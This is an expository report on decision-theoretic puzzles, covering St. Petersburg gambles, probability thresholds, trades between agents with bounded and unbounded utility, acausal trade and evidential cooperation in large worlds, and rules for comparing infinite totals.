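The expected value of the other envelope is more than x exactly when r is greater than ½. The expected contents of an envelope are finite exactly when r is less than ½. With r = ⅓, for example, the other envelope is worth 0.875x on average, so Anne offers to trade only if she finds 1 dollar. Ben then has 2 dollars and refuses.

It is harder to say who would guarantee that a trader meets only such prospects. The other party writes the contract, so her protection has to come from her doubts about whether he will keep it. Suppose she thinks an issuer would pay a St. Petersburg prize of 2ⁿ coins with probability 1/n². Toss n then contributes 1/n² to her expectation instead of 1, and the gamble is worth about 1.64 coins. She needn't be very suspicious, since she still gives the issuer a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a prize of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) coins if she wins it. The coin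 already makes large prizes unlikely, so her confidence doesn't have to fall as fast as it would with a mugger, who can name any payoff without giving odds.

But if her confidence falls only as 1/n, the expectation is infinite. Past payments can't determine whether the expectation is finite, because two traders could agree about every prize ever paid and disagree about all the larger ones. An exchange could ban contracts without a maximum payment, but this helps her only if she is certain that the exchange will enforce the ban, or if she already doubts the promises enough to keep the expectation finite. The guarantee of a finite expectation has to come from her own prior, and the simplicity priors in de Blanc's theorem don't provide it.

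A price of 1.64 coins would also attract the wrong sellers. An issuer who intends to pay every prize, and values coins in proportion to their number, faces an infinite expected loss and won't sell. The issuers who would sell either expect to default or don't mind enormous debts. A buyer who understands this should trust the offer even less.

Moderate doubt about whether the bookmaker will pay is enough to stop McGee's bets. Suppose the bettor thinks there is a 90% chance that the bookmaker will pay whenever she wins, but she always pays when she loses. The first bet is worth 1.35 coins to her and the second 0.025. The third is worth −0.14, and every later bet also has negative value, so she stops after two.

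But doubting large promises doesn't address Aumann's objection. If the agent believes the devil's odds, she still makes all 50,000 exchanges, because every ticket has a finite expected utility. The bargain over A's endless list has no solution either, because the parties could improve any deal with a lottery that has only two outcomes. A best deal exists if large outcomes are also hard enough to deliver. If the chance of producing outcome n falls faster than 2⁻ⁿ, its expected value to A eventually shrinks as n grows.

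### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding any probability of 1/10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 disregards the risk of dying within the next day, and mortality tables put the odds against that at 10,189 to 1. By this rule, only the first 13 prizes of the St. Petersburg gamble count, so the gamble is worth about 13 coins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't follow that such men should ignore the risk just because they do.

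A trader who follows Buffon's rule is easy to exploit. Suppose a merchant offers her one sack of grain to accept a 1-in-100 risk of losing 1,000 sacks. Her expected loss is 9 sacks, so she refuses. The merchant then organizes a raffle with 20,000 tickets and one winner, and offers her 200 contracts, each tied to a different ticket. Each contract pays her 0.005 sacks, and she owes 1,000 sacks if its ticket wins. The risk in each contract is 1 in 20,000, which she ignores, so she signs them all. Together, the contracts pay her one sack and carry a 1-in-100 risk of losing 1,000 sacks, which is the deal she refused.

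She could judge each contract by its effect on everything she holds. She would then sign two, which together carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. With the third, she counts the whole risk, and her expected loss rises from 0 to 0.15 sacks, although this contract on its own adds only 0.05. The price she needs for a contract therefore depends on how many she has already signed.

A merchant can also split the outcomes within a single contract. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, a contract pays 1,000 sacks plus a random number of grains from 1 to 10,000. Each exact payment has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the trader ignores them all and considers the contract worthless. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection using the example of ten years of happy life, which could go in many slightly different ways.

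Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting. A payoff counts as extreme if the probability of getting that much or more, or that much or less, is below the threshold. The agent compares prospects by their expected value without the extreme payoffs, and uses the extreme payoffs only to break ties. The 1,000 sacks now count, because the chance of getting at least that many is ½. But an agent who judges each of the 200 contracts separately is still vulnerable to them. Beckstead and Thomas also think that tail discounting has other implausible consequences.

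The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more flexible rule, on which every lottery has some probability threshold below which a rational agent may ignore outcomes. He argues that no decision can require infinite precision, so a probability close enough to zero may count as zero. Since the threshold can vary from lottery to lottery, the agent isn't committed to ignoring half a million one-in-a-million events. If the 200 contracts come from different merchants, though, she may not know that they belong together. According to the encyclopedia, Smith's rule permits her to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it, so someone who pays a fortune for the St. Petersburg gamble doesn't violate it. The encyclopedia also reports a proof by Yoaav Isaacs that the rule, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small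 rewards.

Anne and Ben's case is worse, because a threshold doesn't stop them from swapping. Whatever Anne finds, the other envelope holds half as much with probability 3/5 or twice as much with probability 2/5, and neither probability is small. A broker could charge each 5% of what they hold to arrange the swap, and both would pay. Before looking, each would have ignored the unlikely pairs, valued the envelopes equally, and refused to pay any fee.

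The rule doesn't help A and B divide their gains either. They can keep A's chance just above the threshold while choosing outcomes further and further down her list, so her expected utility still grows without limit.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of evaluating prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
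- Recklessness: for any certain payoff and any tiny probability, there is some finite payoff that is better at that tiny probability than the first payoff is for certain.
- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

The proof generalizes the devil's offers. It starts with a payoff that is certain. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. Finitely many such steps make the probability as low as one likes, and each prospect is better than the one before. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is also better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

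Agents with bounded utility or a probability threshold are timid. An agent with unbounded utility is reckless even if all her expectations are finite, because recklessness concerns single payoffs at given odds. Risk aversion doesn't necessarily prevent recklessness. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives a chance p of the best outcome a weight r(p) that is smaller than p. But if that weight is above zero and utility has no ceiling, then for any certain payoff, she would prefer a chance p of some larger one.

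Of the three, non-transitivity may cost a trader the most money. If she prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but prefers the first ticket, a guaranteed year, to the last, the devil can lead her through all the exchanges, sell her the first ticket back, and start again, charging a small fee each time.

The effects on trade are as follows:

| Repair | St. Petersburg gamble | Anne and Ben's swap | Sequences of offers | A's endless list |
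| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on utility | Finite price | They don't both gain | Stops McGee's bets | Deals very close to the best possible |
| Doubt about large promises | Finite price if confidence falls fast enough | They don't both gain | Stops McGee's bets | No best deal unless large outcomes are hard to deliver |
| Probability threshold | Finite price | Both still want it | Fails against many small contracts | No best deal |

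A ceiling on utility gives the best results in every column, but it does so by changing the agent's preferences. Someone who values each additional life as much as the last can't adopt a ceiling just because it would make her a better trader.

### Trading a large world for a small one

An agent whose utility has a ceiling and one whose utility has none may also want to trade with each other, because they have the most to gain in different possible worlds. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) returns to an example from an earlier post by Wei Dai. Tom is a total utilitarian, who values a universe by adding up the welfare of everyone in it, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support at least 3↑↑↑3 computations or only 10¹²⁰. They agree that Tom will give Eve all his money, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller one, and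 that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom accepts because money could do far more good in the larger universe.

In a simpler case, the world contains 1 unit of resources with probability 0.9 and a million units with probability 0.1. U values every unit equally, while B values only the first unit he gets. Without a deal, they split the resources equally. Under the deal, B gets one unit in either case, and U gets the rest.

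| | Small world (0.9) | Large world (0.1) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U, equal shares | 0.5 | 500,000 | 50,000.45 |
| B, equal shares | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| U, with the deal | 0 | 999,999 | 99,999.9 |
| B, with the deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

U's expected utility almost doubles, and B gets everything he wants in both worlds. B has no reason to ask for more than his first unit, so they have very little to argue about. Nash's solution is exactly this deal, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution differs from it by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

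U and B have to agree before they know the size of the world. Once they know it is small, each wants the whole unit, and anything one gains the other loses. Once they know it is large, B already has all he wants, so U has nothing to offer him. The deal is like fire insurance, which has to be bought before the fire. It also has to be binding, because nine times out of ten U ends up with nothing and would prefer to take back half a unit.

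A weakness of this example is that B doesn't care about the 499,999 units he gives up. If U expects B to hand them over anyway once the world turns out to be large, U has no reason to give up any of the small world for them. Dai's version avoids this problem, since Eve wants her 100,000 dollars. The simpler example also works if B values the extra units at 0.01 in total, because then he won't give them away for nothing. He loses 0.001 in expectation from the deal and still gains 0.45.

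U would accept the deal even if the large world were very unlikely. With a million units at stake, U gains as long as the probability of the large world is more than about one in a million. With 10³⁰ units, that threshold falls to about one in 10³⁰. U could therefore give up nearly everything in the world that almost certainly exists, which is again reckless. U also can't learn anything from B's willingness to trade, unlike the bettors in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, who could infer something from each other's willingness. B would sign at any probability of the large world short of certainty, since he gains if the world is small and loses nothing if it is large.

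The trade can still work when U's expected utility is infinite. Suppose the world contains 1, 2, 4, 8, … units with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. U's expected utility is then infinite with or without the deal. But if U compares the two options state by state, as in relative expectation theory, the deal costs U half a unit in the smallest world, makes no difference in the next, and gains U an unlimited amount over the larger ones. B's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1. This bargain avoids the problem A and B had with their endless list, because each possible world contains a finite amount to divide and B wants no more than one unit.

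Dai was most interested in people who had never made such a deal. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might imagine the theories as delegates in a parliament, a model proposed by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. While the size of the universe was unknown, the total utilitarian delegates would have traded their influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. If the universe turned out to be small, they would have little influence left. Dai suggested that it might be rational to act as if the delegates had made this deal, but granted in 2018 that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. The deal was never actually made, and a total utilitarian who now knows that the universe is small would be giving up influence in it for influence in a large universe that doesn't exist.

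## Acausal trade in an infinite universe

Unlike Tom and Eve, who could sign their agreement before they learned the size of the universe, acausal traders can't sign anything because they have no way of reaching each other. Instead, each does something that the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same.

### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong models acausal trade with N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and wants to maximize a utility function uᵢ. She can act only in her own room, but agents in other rooms may care about what happens there, so she can give up some of her own utility to increase theirs. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, whether the others are occupied, or what the occupants want.

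In *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of posts, Armstrong considers several rules for how much an agent should give. Under one of them, she multiplies another agent's utility by the probability that the other exists, given that she does. Suppose there are two agents, and producing x units of utility for the other costs an agent x²/2 of her own. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, each stops giving when the next unit would cost q, which happens at x = q. An agent's expected gain is then

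q·q − q²/2 = q²/2

In Armstrong's model, the expected gain from trade is ½ if the other partner certainly exists, but only 1/200 if the chance is one in ten. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because a less likely partner contributes less often and both partners also give less. Treutlein finds a similar, roughly quadratic fall in a bargaining model with square-root returns on resources, and a slower fall with logarithmic returns.

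Having many possible partners can make up for the double decrease. If a million rooms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a partner, and giving to one doesn't increase the sacrifice needed to give to another, the expected gain is ½ again. Compatible goals also help. *Acausal trade* gives the example of an agent who likes staples and another who likes green objects. Both can make green staples while giving up almost nothing.

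An agent still needs a reason to think her partner will keep his side of the bargain. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes the usual proposal, in which the agents have models of each other, perhaps because each knows the other's source code, and each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. This could create an infinite loop, because to predict him she has to work out what he predicts about her. Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 that two computer programs can sometimes avoid this loop and cooperate.

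### Cooperation between similar agents

Oesterheld himself studies a form of cooperation that doesn't require such models, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He introduces it with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, D pays $5 more. But each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. The participants also learn from the letter that Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about problems of this kind. A participant who answers C therefore has evidence that the others will too, and Oesterheld concludes that she should answer C.

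He applies the same reasoning to civilizations that are too far apart to affect each other. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little of it remains. She can produce either 1 more unit of value by her own standards or 100 units for distant agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, someone who cares mostly about art may live in a fascinating world full of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps.

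Arntzenius and colleagues rejected this kind of reasoning when they told adviser 37 to recommend taking his piece of apple. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what her choice causes, defects even against an exact copy of herself. Oesterheld grants that no experiment could settle the matter. If two copies cooperate and do well, the causal decision theorist can say that the other copy would have cooperated anyway, so she would have done better by defecting.

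Writers also disagree about whether ECL is a kind of acausal trade. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a list of objections and replies, says that it typically isn't. An acausal trader does something for another agent on condition that the other agent does something in return. In ECL, an agent cooperates because she takes her choice as evidence that similar agents cooperate.

Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but none of this holds in reverse. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that Alice should help Charlie. If she follows the rule of helping the person whose choice is evidence about her own, Bob probably follows it too and therefore helps Alice. A trader who insisted on getting something back from Charlie would not help him.

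Oesterheld treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' similarity takes the place of mutual modelling. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two. Distant partners are rarely exact copies, so an agent has to work out what a similar mind in a similar position would do if she cooperated, while that mind tries to work out the same thing about her. She can't settle her beliefs about it before she chooses, because those beliefs depend partly on her choice. Oesterheld describes a very similar loop for agents who model each other. *Universes can specialize*, a later post, adds that anyone who wanted to do ECL well would probably simulate many other universes anyway.

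Treutlein's argument seems right about partners who are similar but not identical, although Alice's case suggests that the two ideas can still lead to different choices. The dispute doesn't affect the problem of infinity, because under both ideas an agent adds up what many distant agents do for her values.

### Why the argument needs a large universe

Suppose answering C in Hofstadter's game raises the probability that each other participant answers C by δ. A participant who answers C gives up $5 and expects to gain 19 · $2 · δ from the others, so she should cooperate if δ exceeds about 0.13. With a million other participants, δ only has to exceed 0.0000025. Oesterheld similarly argues that an agent's choice may be only slight evidence about what any one distant civilization does, but if there are enough civilizations, the combined effect outweighs what she can cause directly. He thinks ECL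 matters little between people on Earth, partly because there are too few of them.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that multiplying a tiny probability of influence by an enormous number of agents resembles Pascal's mugging only if an agent has a small chance of influencing everyone and otherwise influences no one. If she instead has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing each of a million agents, she will almost certainly influence between 900 and 1,100 of them, whereas the mugger's victim almost certainly gets nothing.

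This reply works for a million agents, but there may be infinitely many. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark's view that a spatially infinite universe is the simplest and most popular model. Pivato (2023) also says in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* that, according to widely accepted cosmological theories, spacetime and its population are probably infinite. Treutlein considers an infinite universe the most likely kind large enough for ECL. With infinitely many other participants, any δ above zero makes the expected gain infinite, so the $5 no longer matters.

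### One dollar or ten

The main models of acausal trade don't cover an infinite universe. Armstrong expects the real universe to be infinite, but he assumes that N is finite because he doesn't see how to rank infinitely many worlds that can't affect each other. Treutlein assumes finitely many agents and finite utilities. He calls this assumption a problem, but thinks it plausible that a solution to infinite ethics would leave his conclusions unchanged. Oesterheld discusses the subject in one paragraph of an appendix. He is unsure whether acausal influence makes infinite ethics harder or helps to solve it, but he also expects most conclusions from finite ethics to still hold.

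*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* shows what goes wrong if they don't. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many copies of an agent, and each copy gains $1 if they all defect and $10 if they all cooperate. The totals are

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

10 + 10 + 10 + … = ∞

By these totals, defecting is as good as cooperating, so the agent has no reason to trade at all.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that infinite totals are a problem for everyone and that leading proposals for comparing them favour the $10. The second point is fair, but the first understates how much more exposed ECL is to the problem. Someone who ignores acausal influence and can change only finitely many places can compare her options place by place. Everything she can't change cancels, and the remaining differences have a finite sum. Someone who cooperates with infinitely many others has to count changes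 in infinitely many places. According to *On infinite ethics*, an agent might also have infinite influence by ordinary causal means, but that requires stranger scientific assumptions.

Comparing outcomes place by place settles the dollar example because cooperating is better everywhere, with each copy getting $9 more. But when agents with different values compromise, each gains in some places and loses in others.

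### What each type can expect

Treutlein's model includes such gains and losses. It has n civilizations, each in its own part of the universe, and each civilization has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that a civilization of type t gives to any other civilization being of type t′, and let u(t′→t) be the utility that a civilization of type t′ produces for one of type t. The expected utility of a civilization of type t is

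EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′→t)

where the sum runs over all types, including t. The first term is what the civilization does for itself at home, and the second is what it expects from everyone else.

The formula's two main assumptions are that utility is additive, so each civilization's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do, and that which civilization has which type makes no difference.

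One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of civilization, A and B. Each civilization can be selfish and produce 3 units for its own type and none for the other, or cooperate and produce 2 units for each. If the choices were independent, every civilization would be selfish. Treutlein instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice has the highest expected utility given what it indicates about the other agents' choices. He proves that a compromise is such an equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as when everyone is selfish. Many compromises can meet this condition, so the agents still need a bargaining rule to select one.

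If all the civilizations make the same choice, the formula gives these results for either type:

| Civilizations (n) | All selfish | All cooperative | Gain from cooperating, divided by n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,501.5 | 2,000 | 0.4985 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500,001.5 | 2,000,000 | 0.4999985 |

(Treutlein prints 18 and 22 for ten civilizations, which are the values for eleven.)

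With two civilizations, the certain loss at home outweighs the possible gain from the other. As n grows, both totals increase without limit, and in an infinite universe they would tie like the one dollar and the ten. But the last column approaches ½. Treutlein notes that the home term hardly matters when n is large, and concludes that a compromise is then better for type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) · (gain from type t′) > p(t | t) · (loss from type t)

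where the sum now covers only the other types. The right-hand side is there because the other civilizations of type t compromise too, and so produce less of what t wants. Treutlein's model has a finite number of civilizations. Dividing the totals by n and letting n go to infinity extends his condition to an infinite universe, a step that goes beyond his model. In the example, A gains 2 units from each B civilization and loses 1 from each A civilization. If A believes that a share p of civilizations are of type B, the compromise pays when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so p has to exceed ⅓. If A thinks everyone is of type A, it has no one to trade with.

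### Shares of an infinite population

In an infinite universe, this condition requires each type to make up a definite share of all civilizations. Suppose there are infinitely many civilizations of each type. If someone lists them alternately, A, B, A, B, the share of B is ½ and A gains from the compromise. If she lists three A civilizations for every B, the share of B is ¼ and A loses. Both lists contain every civilization exactly once. From A's point of view, the differences add up as follows:

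−1 + 2 − 1 + 2 − … = +∞

−1 − 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 − … = −∞

As in the Pasadena game, the result depends on the order of counting, here of civilizations rather than coin-toss outcomes. Their positions in space might supply a natural order, but even then the shares may never converge. Suppose someone travelling outward passes one civilization of type A, then four of type B, then 16 of type A, with each block four times as long as the last. The share of B so far keeps swinging between about ⅕ and ⅘, and the compromise is bad for A at one extreme and for B at the other.

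*Universes can specialize* suggests that agents with different attitudes to infinities, or different weights on possible universes, might have reason to trade because of those differences, as Tom and Eve did because they cared about universes of different sizes. The agents would first need some way to predict each other's attitudes.

Dividing by n can also change an agent's preferences if she is uncertain about n. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance of a thousand civilizations, all of type A, or a million, half of them of type B. Cooperating reduces A's total utility by 1,000 units in the small universe and increases it by about 500,000 in the large one, so her expected total is higher if she cooperates. Per civilization, though, she loses 1 in the small universe and gains ½ in the large one, so her expected average is higher if she is selfish. Dividing by a known n only rescales utility,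 but when n is uncertain, the division removes the extra weight that a total utilitarian gives to larger universes.

The average is also unaffected by anything that happens in only finitely many places. If one civilization doubled the welfare of everyone within its reach, without making anyone worse off, the average over an infinite universe would stay the same. An agent could use local differences to break ties, as Maggie did with the park. Pivato nevertheless argues that averages over space and time are the best way to evaluate an infinite population.

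### Total, average and bounded values

Caring about average welfare is different from dividing an additive utility by n, the number of civilizations. The civilizations' choices don't change n, but average welfare is total welfare divided by the number of people, and other civilizations can change that number by creating more people.

According to *Acausal trade*, this makes average-style values almost impossible to trade with. A partner can help an agent with total-style values by making more of what she wants, and a 50% chance of two such partners is as good as one for certain. Now suppose an agent wants to raise average welfare, which is 7, and a distant partner creates a billion people with a welfare of 6. The average falls, even though all of them have good lives. Armstrong thinks such an agent would do best if only one agent were trying to maximize her values.

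Other values fall in between. Someone who wants many different flourishing humans gains less from each new partner, because separate civilizations may produce duplicates. Someone with average-style values also has less reason to act as if the universe were large. Oesterheld observes that an average utilitarian might have more influence in a small universe, and so might sensibly act as if the universe were small.

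Bounded values have a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent's utility is V/(V + 100), where V is the total welfare in the universe. If there is no other welfare, a distant civilization's contribution of 100 units raises the agent's utility by 0.5. If other civilizations have already contributed 100 units, the same contribution raises it by only about 0.17. Because the gain depends on what others contribute, u(t′→t) has no fixed value, and Treutlein's formula no longer applies.

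The ceiling doesn't resolve the agent's original indifference either. Whether each of infinitely many copies gets $1 or $10, the total is infinite, so the universe has the maximum utility of 1.

She could instead cap what each civilization can contribute. Utility is then still a sum, and the average can't exceed the cap. The total may still be infinite, so the cap is useful only with division by n or another rule for comparing infinite totals. Its advantage over a ceiling on the whole universe is that it needn't change anyone's values. A total utilitarian could accept it as a claim about physics, if every civilization has limited resources and can produce only so much welfare from them.

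### A continuum of value systems

Treutlein worries more about the variety of agents than about infinite totals. His model has finitely many types, but he thinks there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems.

If values vary continuously, the condition for a worthwhile compromise would have to count losses from civilizations with nearly the same values as the agent, because they also produce less of what she wants when they compromise. The share of civilizations with exactly her values, p(t | t), may be zero. If the inequality counted only losses from her own type, the loss term would then disappear, and she would wrongly conclude that she gives up almost nothing by compromising.

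Treutlein suggests approximating the continuum by dividing it into finitely many types. This should work for the averages if small differences in values make only small differences to what one civilization produces for another. Choosing a compromise is harder, because if the agents maximize a Nash product with one factor for each type, splitting a type into two nearly identical ones gives its values twice the influence. Weighting each factor by the type's share of the population would prevent this, but only if the shares are well defined.

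Infinitely many types can also make the average diverge. If an agent gives probability 2⁻ᵏ to a civilization being of type k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a civilization of type k would produce 2ᵏ units for her, she faces a St. Petersburg gamble over value systems. Her expected average is infinite, so dividing by n doesn't help. A cap on what any civilization can produce for her rules this out.

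Treutlein leaves open whether the general case raises new kinds of problems. In 2017, Oesterheld wrote that the Foundational Research Institute listed infinite ethics as a promising area for future research, partly because of its consequences for this kind of cooperation. The institute's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, says in its *Overview* of the field that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

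## Rules for comparing infinite totals in acausal bargaining

An acausal trader in an infinite universe needs a way to compare outcomes whose totals are all infinite. Philosophers have proposed several comparison rules, mostly without trade in mind. The calculations below without a named source are this report's own applications of the published definitions to trade.

With a few more details, the earlier choice between one dollar and ten can test rules for comparing infinite totals. Infinitely many copies of an agent live far apart, and each has a distant partner with different values who reasons as she does. Everyone can either keep a dollar for their own values (defect) or give it up to do ten dollars' worth of good by their partner's values (cooperate). The agent's values gain $1 per copy if everyone defects and $10 per copy if everyone cooperates.

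The least controversial rule subtracts one outcome from the other at each place and adds up the differences. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, calls it Additivity. If C(l) and D(l) are the values at place l when everyone cooperates and when everyone defects, cooperation is at least as good if

Σ [C(l) − D(l)] ≥ 0

provided that the order of adding makes no difference. Here the sum is 9 + 9 + 9 + …, which is infinite in every order, so cooperation is better. Almost every proposal for ranking infinite worlds agrees with Additivity, as Wilkinson notes. But Additivity gives no answer for Treutlein's compromise between types A and B, in which A gains 2 units from each B civilization and loses 1 from each A civilization, because there the order of counting matters. Traders need a stronger rule for such cases.

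### Totals inside a growing region

In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing the totals inside a region of space and time that keeps growing. Let R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on be larger and larger regions around some place. Cooperation is better if there is a number n such that

C(Rₘ) > D(Rₘ) for every m greater than n

where C(Rₘ) and D(Rₘ) are the totals inside region Rₘ. If the region contains N copies, the totals are 10N and N dollars, so cooperation is ahead as soon as the region includes one copy. In 2014 Frank Arntzenius extended the rule to uncertain outcomes by using the expected value in each region. If cooperating gives every copy $10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, the expected total is 10pN, and the agent should cooperate when p is greater than 1/10.

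The ranking can depend on the shape of the region. For example, an agent at one crossing on a square grid might consider a compromise that gives her a loss of 2 units at every crossing due north, south, east or west of her and a gain of 3 units at every crossing on the two diagonals through her. If the region is a square that grows by one line in each direction at every step, each step adds four losses and four gains, so her total rises by 4 units. If the region is a diamond whose corners move out by one line at every step, each step adds four losses but only every second step adds four gains, so her total falls by 4 units every two steps.

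Vallentyne and Kagan require the region to grow uniformly, which suggests a circle. Inside a growing circle, the compromise gains about half a unit per step. But *On infinite ethics* observes that uniform growth is hard to define exactly. Ord points out that physical space seems to have no privileged origin and that relativity complicates matters further.

The lack of an origin is a particular problem for trade. Suppose a deal along an endless line of places lowers value by 1 unit at every place west of a boundary stone and raises it by 1 unit at every place east of it. An agent who lives five places east of the stone and expands the region outward from her home eventually counts ten more gains than losses. Her copy five places west counts ten more losses than gains. They have the same values and follow the same rule, but only one would accept the deal. Vallentyne and Kagan avoid this disagreement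 by requiring the same result from every starting point, which leaves the deal unranked.

The rule also gives strange importance to how far apart people are. In an example from *On infinite ethics*, someone could pull an endless line of happy planets an inch closer together without anyone on them noticing. This would raise the total within a region by an amount that grows without limit as the region expands, so by this rule it would justify adding any finite number of dystopias.

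### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses growing regions to argue that even people who doubt evidential decision theory should usually follow it. In its example, an altruistic agent can take either the first of two boxes or both. The first contains ten doses of a cure if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected her to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. The second always contains one dose. Each dose saves a life.

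Under evidential decision theory, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average, which is 8.8 more than the 1.1 saved by taking both. Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves one more life whatever they contain, because the predictor has already filled them. If the agent gives evidential decision theory a probability of 1% and causal decision theory 99%, the case for taking one box has a weight of 0.01 · 8.8 = 0.088 and the case for taking both has a weight of 0.99 · 1 = 0.99, so she takes both.

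Distant agents who face similar choices can reverse this. If her taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to take one box, then with N such agents the evidential stakes are 8.8 · (1 + 0.01N), which outweigh the causal stakes when N is greater than 1,025.

In an infinite universe, an agent has infinitely many correlated agents, and infinitely many lives are saved whether she takes one box or two. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use Arntzenius's version of the growing region. They assume that every large enough region contains more agents who tend to choose as she does than agents who tend to choose the opposite. As the region grows, the evidential stakes then grow without limit, while the causal stakes stay at one life. She should therefore take one box if she gives evidential decision theory any probability above zero.

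This makes the wager stronger than one might want. Suppose the agent in the dollar example thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that a choice should count as evidence about what others do. By causal reasoning, defecting gains her a dollar. But if the region contains more than about 111,000 copies, the total at stake, at $9 per copy, outweighs that dollar even after she divides it by a million. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that this is a kind of Pascal's mugging for people who are nearly certain of causal decision theory, but argues that nobody should be so certain.

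MacAskill and colleagues concede that their rule can conflict with the Pareto principle for people, under which a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. *On infinite ethics* gives an example from Amanda Askell's dissertation. Two worlds contain the same people, living on an endless chain of islands. Three out of four people on every island are happy in the first world, but only one in four is in the second. The first world is better when the two are compared over growing regions, but Askell arranges the people so that the second is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none. She also shows that anyone who keeps the Pareto principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, has to leave many pairs of infinite worlds unranked. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid leaving so many pairs unranked.

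### Deals with uncertain results

Arntzenius's extension is one of several methods that first calculate the expected value at each place and then compare the places. Wilkinson objects that such methods can recommend a prospect that is certain to turn out worse.

In Wilkinson's example, a new source of energy brings a temporary benefit followed by pollution that never ends. The future is a series of stages, with 1 person in the first, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. With probability 2⁻ʲ, the benefit comes in stage j, when each person gains 2 units. Each later stage loses 1 unit in total, shared equally among its people. The benefit totals 2ʲ units, which is finite, but the losses, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, are infinite, so every possible outcome is infinitely worse than not using the energy source.

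Yet everyone expects to gain. A person in the second stage has a ¼ chance of gaining 2 units and a ½ chance of losing ½, for an expected gain of ¼. In the third stage the expected gain is 1/16, in the fourth 1/64, and so on. The total benefit is 2ʲ with probability 2⁻ʲ, which makes it a St. Petersburg gamble spread over many people. If each person sent a representative to bargain, all the representatives would accept the deal.

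Wilkinson argues that a decision theory should help people bring about what they ultimately care about, and that someone who adds up value ultimately cares about making the world better. That seems right for an agent who cares about the whole universe, but a representative who cares about only one person has no such reason to refuse.

Wilkinson's alternative is to choose one possible outcome as a baseline, subtract it from each of the others place by place, and only then average over the probabilities:

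Σᵢ P(Wᵢ) · Σ [Vᵢ(l) − V₀(l)]

Here Vᵢ(l) is the value at place l in outcome Wᵢ, V₀(l) is its value in the baseline, and the inner sum runs over all places. Suppose one option gives 1 unit everywhere and the other gives an even chance of (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …) or (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …). If the baseline is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble is worth ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5, so the gamble is better. (Wilkinson prints 4½ for the gamble.) In the energy source case, every outcome of using the source is worth −∞ relative to leaving it alone, so the agent refuses.

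If the differences are themselves infinite, Wilkinson compares their sizes. Suppose again that cooperating gives every copy $10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while defecting gives every copy $1 for certain. The step from $1 to $10 everywhere is nine times as large as the step from nothing to $1 everywhere. Cooperating gives the agent a chance p of the larger step and a chance 1 − p of missing the smaller one, so the comparison is

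9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

which is positive when p is greater than 1/10, the same threshold as with growing regions.

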